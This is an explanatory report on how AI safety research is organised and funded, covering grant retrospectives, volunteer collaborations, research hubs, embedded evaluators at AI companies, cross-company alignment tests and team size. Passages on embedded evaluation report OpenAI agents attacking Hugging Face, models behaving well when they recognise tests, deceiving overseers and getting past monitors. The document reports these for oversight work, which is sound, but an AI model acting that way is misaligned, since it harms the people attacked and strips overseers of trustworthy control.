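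*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere excluded five because of possible conflicts of interest and graded the other 23, worth $803,650 in total. For each one, he searched Google and two forums for what the grantee had produced in the two years or more since, and judged whether the result met expectations.

Six grants did better than expected and five about as well as expected. Three fell short of what Sempere thought the fund had hoped for, and three failed. He found very little information about the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but his table shows 11 successes out of 23, or 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If the six unknown grants all succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some may have, because when he followed up on a few grants, he found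 work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The retrospective is weak evidence about independent researchers in particular. It covers 23 grants, under 3% of those the fund eventually made, including one for Robert Miles's YouTube videos on alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere kept most of the individual grades private to spare the grantees, so readers can't separate the researchers' grades from everyone else's. He consulted few other people, and the fund has given him a grant for his own research.

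His most useful observation is that applicants who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did significantly better. A funder could therefore fund only people who have first worked for free, which would improve the success rate but exclude anyone who can't afford to.

No comparable public grading of the fund's later grants seems to exist. A former chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had assessed the fund, but its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization can't rely on that assessment for the successor, which has new staff and a different scope. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

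### EleutherAI, from chat server to nonprofit

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Its first members wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. There was no formal membership, and anyone could join the server, read almost every conversation and start helping.

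A project usually began when one member had an idea and ran the first experiments alone. If others were interested, the member recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's donated computing power. The project might also get its own channel, which members who were not involved could follow and offer advice in. Much of the work was easy to divide. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, combines 22 smaller datasets, which different people could gather separately. Volunteers could also add tests one at a time to the group's evaluation software.

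The computing power came from companies. EleutherAI's *Year One* describes an unpaid exchange with CoreWeave, a cloud provider, which would supply enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, the group would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to make the model cheaper to run, and publish its weights. The largest model the group had released by 2022 had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, but it was the largest English language model available to the public at the time.

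Working in public made EleutherAI fast. According to its *Year Two*, a member took newly released OpenAI image models and within six days built a system that could draw from written descriptions. OpenAI had released the models because it thought they could produce only a limited range of images. The engineering was impressive, but it was also a warning, because nobody had to approve the work. Phang and colleagues say the group thought carefully before releasing its major models, but they concede that it could not give every public discussion the same scrutiny and relied on community norms.

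The group also relied on openness to maintain the quality of its work. Phang and colleagues compare this to open-source software, where many readers find the bugs, and report that the informal setting encouraged people to share failed experiments. The approach probably works better for software than for research conclusions. Users notice when a program crashes, but readers may not notice that an experiment lacks a proper control, and no volunteer has a duty to check. Openness also let better-funded groups take an idea and publish it first, a risk the members accepted.

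They found it harder to keep volunteers. Phang and colleagues write that people who were enthusiastic at first would gradually do less, deliver late or not deliver at all. If a project needs five volunteers and each has a 10% chance of quitting in any month, the chance that all five are still working after six months is about 4%. A sensible organizer therefore divides the work into pieces that a newcomer can take over. A searchable record of every discussion makes the handover easier.

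In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute. According to The NonProfit Times, its leaders wrote that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors" and that more than 20 of them could now work full-time. Marchuk's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* also lists Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, as supporters. Analytics India Magazine's *Is EleutherAI Closely Following OpenAI’s Route?* reported that two key founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, stepped down to work on other AI research, but that the Discord server stayed open.

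EleutherAI began as a volunteer collaboration. In the 18 months before it became a research organization, its members wrote 28 papers, trained dozens of models and released ten codebases, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Alignment was a small part of this work. The group had hosted discussions, reading groups and blog posts on alignment from early on, but Phang and colleagues list its interpretability research as still unpublished in 2022. Its main contribution to alignment was probably to give outsiders models whose internals they could study. It later released the Pythia models with copies saved throughout training, so researchers could study how a model's internal structures develop.

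EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Safety is one of its three lines of work. The institute has kept some of its earlier openness, but it now needs donations every year, as METR and FAR.AI do.

### AI Safety Camp and Apart Research

AI Safety Camp and Apart Research resemble fellowships in that both have paid staff and set dates. Their participants are mostly volunteers, however, and those at AI Safety Camp work under a research lead who proposed the project, often without an established mentor.

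AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and now runs online for about three months. Research leads interview and choose their own teams, partly because the camp's reviewers had struggled to judge who would suit a specialized project. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects for this year, with participants expected to work 10 hours a week.

According to AI Safety Camp, an earlier edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per team, which is the size of the lie-detector group. Working 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, the group would contribute 650 hours, about 3% of the time it would put into the two-year project. In that time it could test one step of the plan on a small model but could not build the detector.

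AI Safety Camp is cheap to run because it doesn't have to pay its participants. It once budgeted $58,000 for a minimal edition, nearly all of it for two organizers' salaries over four months. With 130 participants, that would be about $450 each. Even this was hard to raise. During the edition with 26 projects, the organizers warned that their personal savings were running out and that the camp would probably end if they had to find other work. The camp survived, but a collaboration of 130 people can depend on two or three organizers.

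By the time of that warning, the camp had commissioned the assessment by Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research. They examined the publications of 101 participants from three online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects, and the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight of those 21. Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

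That would be a bargain, but the estimate depends on very few responses. Of the 24 people who answered their survey, four considered the camp pivotal. If none of the other 225 or so alumni would have said the same, the rate falls to 1.6% and the cost rises to between $38,000 and $188,000 per researcher. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, since some of those who didn't reply must have benefited. On the other hand, one publication is a low bar for calling someone a researcher, and Holton and Yagudin did not try to measure the quality of the work.

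They also disclose that two of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, attended the camp, and they use Leech as their example of a typical researcher it produced. Holton investigated independently, and Arb deserves credit for the disclosure, but a donor should want a second opinion.

The camp's research is harder to judge. Holton and Yagudin mention dozens of completed projects, and follow-on work received about $600,000 in outside grants. But in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a defender of the camp noted that one list of its papers had only eight entries. The people who met there may matter more than the papers. The organizers count two founders of Apollo Research among the alumni.

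Apart Research runs research sprints, also called hackathons, in which teams usually have a weekend to produce a short report. By November 2025, it had counted more than 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons and 485 reports. Its Meetup page later listed more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers. Even if every paper grew out of a sprint, fewer than one report in twenty became one, which is not a bad rate for weekend projects. Apart also runs a fellowship, so some of the papers probably came more from months of further work than from the weekend.

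Sprints suit tasks that many people can attempt at once. METR used one to create hundreds of tasks for testing AI agents and to look for people to hire, and Goodfire used another to try out its interpretability tools. Apart reported these figures itself, and no outside assessment like Arb's seems to be available. Its total of 6,000 participants may count people more than once if they attended several events.

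### Who can afford the freedom

The case for independent research is strongest for ideas that a hiring manager or thesis examiner would find odd. A company would have had little reason to hire Byrnes to study the brain. Independent research is also relatively cheap. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting a researcher for a year cost about $80,000, compared with a base salary of $200,000 to $300,000 for technical staff at private organizations. Part of the saving comes at the researcher's expense, because the grant has to cover what an employer would normally provide.

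People with savings, a partner who earns a salary or a low rent can accept those terms more easily than people with children or debts. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which excludes some talented people because of where they live. Supporters can fairly reply that companies and universities exclude far more people. One commenter on the camp assessment recalled an acceptance rate of about 80% for the 2018 camp and about 3% for MATS in 2023. EleutherAI required no application, though volunteers still needed free evenings. Phang and colleagues describe people with little background in computer science who were leading projects or contributing heavily within weeks.

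Funders answer the complaint about unfinished work by pointing out that a few great successes can make up for many failures. EA Funds tells donors that it expects most grants from its new fund to return little or nothing. The reasoning is sound, but it makes a poor record hard to distinguish from bad luck. A fund that expects failures should publish the results of all its grants, including those that produced nothing. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026.

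Isolation is harder to fix. A lone researcher can lose six months to a mistake that a colleague might have spotted in an afternoon, and forum readers rarely work through forty pages of a stranger's mathematics. Joining a collaboration's discussions helps, and so does finding one person who will read every draft. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo regards independent work as a stopgap. He is probably right about people who want to run experiments on large models, because they will soon need engineers and a computing budget. But a theorist with modest expenses and one good critic could reasonably work independently for years.

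## Shared offices, exchanges of staff and joint studies

An independent researcher can get some of the benefits of having colleagues by renting a desk near other researchers. Organizations share buildings for the same reason. A few also lend each other staff or run joint studies, which requires them to reveal information they could keep private if they only shared a building.

### Research hubs

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses organizations and individuals who work on technical safety, governance and forecasting. More than 100 people from nonprofits, universities, companies and government use it each week, and hundreds more visit each year, according to its job advert for an Operations Coordinator. Constellation also runs training fellowships and an incubator for new organizations.

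Researchers from elsewhere can apply to work at Constellation for three to six months. Its *Visiting Fellowship* page invites applications from anyone who works full-time on AI safety. The centre pays for travel, housing in Berkeley, and weekday lunches and dinners, and expects fellows to come in at least three days a week on average. No activities are compulsory, according to a listing on the Effective Altruism website. Selection had two stages in 2023. The 2025 call, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, sought people who had not spent much time in the office and aimed to make visits easier for people living outside the San Francisco area.

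The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its first occupants included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, the interpretability company Leap Labs and two training programmes, according to its founders' announcement a few months later. Organizations and individual researchers apply for membership. Residents get a desk, meals and 24-hour access, while affiliate members can attend talks and workshops. Leaders of several resident organizations, including Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, sat on LISA's advisory board.

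Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023, although people still wanted to use them. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace gave their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that the offices' value depended on whether the surrounding community of AI safety researchers and effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and his trust fell further after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the community's largest donors. By 2023 he thought that helping everyone around him grow was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the money and effort.

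If the Lightcone Offices did help people work together, they would have sped up work Habryka no longer trusted, which would have made his worry more serious. Their closure is therefore not evidence that shared offices fail to produce collaboration.

### Do neighbours work together?

Hubs choose their members, and people often join because they already know someone there. Counting the papers that people in the same hub write together would therefore prove little about whether sharing an office leads to collaboration. Better evidence comes from workplaces where chance or necessity determined where people sat.

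The removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move into whatever space was available. Christian Catalini used these moves in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) to study the effect of sharing a location, which made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had difficulty finding each other, and pairs that later moved apart did not collaborate less. Neighbours took on more strong projects together but also more weak ones, presumably because trying something with the people next door takes little effort.

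In *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2022) studied 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building that assigned offices at random. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than start-ups on different floors. Copying a neighbour's software is much easier than doing research together, so the study is better evidence that proximity spreads information than that it leads to joint projects.

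In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau and colleagues tested whether brief meetings, rather than shared offices, lead researchers to collaborate. They invited biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a grant to share ideas in 90-minute sessions, and randomly assigned who would meet whom. Attending the same session raised a pair's chance of applying together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. If the effect were the same in a hub of 100 people, and each of its 4,950 pairs met once in this way, the hub could expect about six extra joint applications.

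None of these studies concerned AI safety, but together they make it plausible that a hub leads to collaborations that would not otherwise happen. They also suggest that where people sit matters, and that an organization without a hub could get some of the benefit by bringing researchers together for a few well-planned afternoons.

The Jussieu data also support a common objection to hubs, that people who share a room start to think alike. Laboratories grew more similar in their topics and the papers they cited while they shared a location, and diverged again after they separated. This could be harmful in alignment research, where nobody knows which agenda will work, because a hundred people may spend years on the most popular idea in the building even if it is wrong. The co-working study gives some reason for optimism, since knowledge spread most between start-ups that socialized but did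 different things. Start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours performed best, but only if they socialized.

Temporary visits seem a sensible compromise. Fellows have less time to absorb the opinions of the people they work beside, and if the Jussieu result applies to them, they can keep their new collaborators after they leave. That is less certain for fellows who go home to another continent, because the laboratories that separated at Jussieu were still in Paris.

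Sharing a building with company employees also creates the kind of social ties that METR discloses and that Gyges thinks undermine its independence. Evaluators can avoid discussing an assessment over lunch more easily than they can avoid liking the people whose work they assess.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Their employer lends them to the company, but they are supposed to remain independent of it.

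OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on site after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The company also set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to one week of the two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

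The three still produced a 91-page report. OpenAI's own account was 38 pages and covered the whole two months in less depth. The three had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk said the agents tended to believe the reasoning of the models they were investigating. A larger team with more time could have checked more of the records itself, so OpenAI's limits probably affected the quality of the findings as well as their scope.

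Over roughly the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted from it.

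Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave well because it recognizes it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it was also arguing for its own services. The Hugging Face attack still supports the paper's first point, because no test of a finished model could have prevented an attack that began during development.

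#### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company can work with an auditor without giving them the access an employee has.

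OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes its findings. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its overseers, which the company is unlikely to fix in a few weeks.

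#### Anthropic's arrangement

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with alignment colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator and mentions early discussions with several organizations, including Hugging Face.

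METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November study, shows that good access does not guarantee that the evidence can be made public. METR could give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

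Those redactions went beyond the narrow categories Anthropic had limited itself to in October. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information. The assessment may have had different terms from the wider arrangement, but outsiders should read each report's terms before relying on the general promise.

#### OpenAI's arrangement

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and copies of models saved during training.

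Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to thezvi.

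METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi says looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

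Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models. They can see the models' written reasoning and many past transcripts, and can request more access. They will report publicly what access OpenAI granted or refused. If they disagree with the company, they can appeal to its executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete findings.

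Transluce controls what its report concludes, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot includes at least one such model, and access to internal models is one of the main reasons for working inside a company. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the results will reach the board committee but not the public.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also objected that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for more names.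 This restriction is serious because an assessor who doesn't know about a problem won't know whom to ask for.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. By the start of December, Anthropic had given one team something close to what it promised, while OpenAI had started more assessments, but under terms well short of Altman's pledge.

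### Studies by competing companies

A joint study can require less trust than embedding a single researcher in another organization. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's models. Each company let the other query its released models, with some safeguards switched off so they would not interrupt the tests. Neither had to hand over weights, training data or unreleased models.

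Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Three other OpenAI models were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exercise is hard to dismiss as marketing because Anthropic published results that favored a competitor's model.

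VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic compared findings with OpenAI because no single team can explore all the situations in which a model might misbehave. A company may also unintentionally train its models to do well on the tests it designs. A competitor's tests are less likely to have that problem. The exercise came too late to affect any launch, because both companies had released newer models by the time they published their results in late August.

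The same summer, more than 40 researchers signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper about the reasoning that models write down before they answer. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and several universities. Tomek Korbak of the UK institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo led the work, and both later joined OpenAI.

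The paper argues that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but that this ability could easily be lost. Further training could make the reasoning less readable or less honest, and new designs might let models reason without words. It recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor each model and consider the results when deciding how to train the next one. The companies' researchers contributed their views and signed the paper, but it did not require their employers to reveal how they trained their models or to change anything.

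#### What stops companies from sharing more

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so it allows some kinds of cooperation more readily than others. Publishing the results of each other's tests is unlikely to cause legal trouble, because customers learn more and both companies can still sell what they like. An agreement to delay new models, or never to build a certain kind, restricts what customers can buy. A court might accept safety as a justification, but few company lawyers would want to test that argument. The proposal by Balesni and colleagues that companies give up designs that hide a model's reasoning is closer to this second kind of agreement, and would carry less legal risk if a government endorsed it.

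Collaboration also creates security risks. A detailed account of how a model got past its monitors could help other researchers build better monitors, but it could also help an attacker. Embedded evaluators increase the risk because they may assess several companies and later work for one of them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to stop assessors from taking its secrets straight to a competitor.

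Commercial rivalry can interfere even with tests of public models. Shortly before the results of the 2025 exercise came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception let such cooperation continue, but only as long as Anthropic chose to allow it.

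Companies can give confidential information to a third party instead of to each other. American airlines do this when they pool flight data in a safety programme run with the Federal Aviation Administration. METR played a similar role for the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval for what it could disclose, and then wrote the public comparison. No company had to show its secrets to another, but each could keep embarrassing facts out of the public version.

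A company can also run an outside group's test itself and return only the scores. The five lie-detector researchers could finish their detector on open models and then ask a company to try it on a frontier model. This would keep the company's weights private and spare the researchers a move. But if the detector failed, they could not tell whether the method was at fault or the company had set it up badly, unless one of them could inspect the setup in person.

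## Small teams and large projects

"Team size" can mean the number of authors on a paper, the number of people working under one plan, or the number an organization employs. Two of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack came from METR, which has dozens of staff, but the investigating team was very small. A university centre can have 20 doctoral students, each with a separate thesis, and a survey paper can have 32 authors who each wrote a few pages. The effort needed for coordination depends mostly on how many people share a plan, but nearly all the statistical evidence on team size is based on author counts.

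### What coordination costs

In a group of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, more than 120 times as many. Suppose each pair needs ten minutes a week to keep their work compatible. Each person then spends 40 minutes a week on this in the group of five and over eight hours, a full working day, in the group of fifty.

Large projects, including the Manhattan Project, limit the number of pairs of people who have to coordinate by dividing people into smaller teams. Ten teams of five, whose leaders coordinate with each other, have only 145 such pairs: 100 within the teams and 45 among the leaders. But a researcher who notices something relevant to another team has to convince a leader that it is worth passing on. This can be a serious problem in alignment research, because the first sign that a model is misbehaving may look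 like a minor bug to the team that finds it.

Some work needs little coordination. EleutherAI's volunteers could divide up the Pile because none of its datasets depended on another. The five lie-detector researchers could not divide their work as easily, because whoever built the detector would keep finding that the deceptive models needed retraining. Adding five more people would probably slow the team down for the first few months, while the original five trained them.

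### Do small teams have the new ideas?

The best-known evidence in favour of small teams is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), a Nature study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to "disrupt" earlier work by drawing attention away from it, while large teams tended to develop it.

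They measured this with the disruption index, D = (i − j)/(i + j + k). For a given paper, i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, j the number that cite both it and at least one source, and k the number that cite only the sources. If i = 60, j = 20 and k = 120, then D = 40/200 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, when all these later papers cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, to 1, when they all cite the paper but none of its sources.

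*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the overall effect of team size on disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content, so the effect isn't only due to unconventional people preferring small teams. However, small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may be responsible, or that a funded proposal ties a small team to its plan.

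#### The dispute over the index

The main criticism is that D depends on how many sources a paper lists. Suppose the paper in the example had listed more sources. Ten of the 60 papers that cited it but none of its sources might also cite one of the added sources, and another 100 papers might cite the added sources but not the paper itself. Then i = 50, j = 30 and k = 220, and D falls from 0.2 to about 0.07 although the research is the same. Larger teams tend to list more sources, so they could score lower for this reason alone.

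Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, analysed 7.8 million articles with controls for this problem. They found that team size had a very small effect on disruption, which turned positive at about eight authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that their critics had counted only the first five years of citations, and that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention. They reproduced the positive effect with a five-year limit and found a negative one when they counted ten years or more.

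That reply does not address a newer test by Huang and Xie (2026). In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. D then rose with team size, whether they counted 2 years of citations or 30. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. It ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones about 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for D. Larger teams were also more disruptive on the new index.

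Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) responded in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index gives an obscure source as much weight as a central one. A source with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score, so a long list of obscure sources pushes the average up. They pointed to a Nobel-winning experiment on ultracold sodium, which extended a discovery that another group had just made with rubidium. D gives the sodium paper −0.55, which seems right for a paper that developed earlier work, while the new index gives it +0.61.

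Their objection to the new index is convincing, but their defence of small teams is incomplete. They found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were more likely to produce the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. They did not report the same test for whether small teams were more likely to produce the most disruptive papers, which is the half of the claim that people cite in favour of small teams.

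Little of this applies to alignment anyway. The 2017 version found consistent exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Most alignment papers belong to those fields, and many are too new to have ten years of citations. A director deciding whether to hire a sixth researcher should give more weight to how well the project can be divided than to these findings.

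#### Who leads within a team

Teams of the same size can also divide work differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used the contribution statements of 89,575 papers to calculate the share of each paper's authors who did leading work, such as conceiving the study or writing it up. A ten-author team is hierarchical if two authors lead (a share of 0.2) and flat if eight do (0.8). They then trained a model to estimate the share for 16.4 million other papers.

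Flatter teams combined more unusual topics. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. People at the top published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams, with team size taken into account.

Xu and colleagues did not establish the cause, which may be that exploratory projects are easier to lead jointly. They also found that hierarchical teams had become more common since 1950, whereas *Not Just Large* (2026), which used contribution statements from 150,817 publications, found teams becoming flatter in every country it studied. A director can still test the idea by putting a junior researcher in charge of a question, which requires no hiring and is easy to reverse.

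### The same method at two scales

Interpretability research offers a close comparison between a small team and a large one. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published a paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of punctuation. The team studied small models from EleutherAI's public Pythia series.

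Anthropic published a similar result on a tiny model a month later, and in May 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for errors in computer code. The 2024 paper had more than 20 authors. The project required access to the model's weights and engineers who could collect and process enormous amounts of its internal activity, so Cunningham's group could not have done it.

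Anthropic would have found it harder to justify the expense before anyone had shown that the method worked on small models. Wu and colleagues found a similar sequence in their data, in which large teams built on the earlier successes of small ones. Cunningham joined Anthropic and co-wrote the 2024 paper. The comparison suggests that a project should grow once its members know what they want to build at scale and can divide the work.

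### Redwood Research and the need for managers

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had ten staff in October 2021 and planned to become a much larger alignment laboratory. At its peak it had 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. By spring 2023, after several rounds of layoffs and other departures, it had ten.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, called trying to grow too quickly its most important mistake so far. He wrote that this had led to other mistakes, put stress on inexperienced managers and given some employees an unexpectedly bad experience. He thought it had happened partly because Redwood lacked a clear idea of the kind of research it wanted to produce and had not yet shown that it could produce it reliably. Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on Redwood's board, and Ajeya Cotra had both repeatedly warned him about this. Thomas had feared that waiting for clarity in such a confusing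 field would make Redwood learn more slowly.

His fear was reasonable, but hiring is an expensive way to learn. Going from 10 researchers to 15 raises the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from 45 to 105, and better meetings won't help much if nobody is sure what the group is trying to produce. In December 2023, four Redwood researchers published the paper that established AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Redwood's most influential idea did not need a team of 15, though this does not prove that shrinking helped.

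Growing groups often lack managers. In early 2024, the MATS training programme interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts about the people AI safety teams needed. It described three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas into new lines of experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and improve on the results. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to manage it and make everyone else more productive. Organizations with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted iterators, followed by engineers, while those with 10 to 30 wanted amplifiers most.

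Redwood's account fits this pattern, since Redwood grew past ten people while its managers were still learning. Employers said in the interviews what they wanted, which may differ from what would have helped them, but senior researchers are still scarce in 2026. Larger groups also need staff who do no research, such as METR's operations team, whereas the five lie-detector researchers could share the paperwork.

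### Teams that include AI agents

The number of authors on a paper may soon be an even worse guide to the work behind it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) has three authors, but it reports on an Anthropic study in which AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build this kind of automated researcher in 2023.

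The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour. It then received a score that combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. The researchers held back an additional benchmark that the agents never saw, and for all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on that benchmark too.

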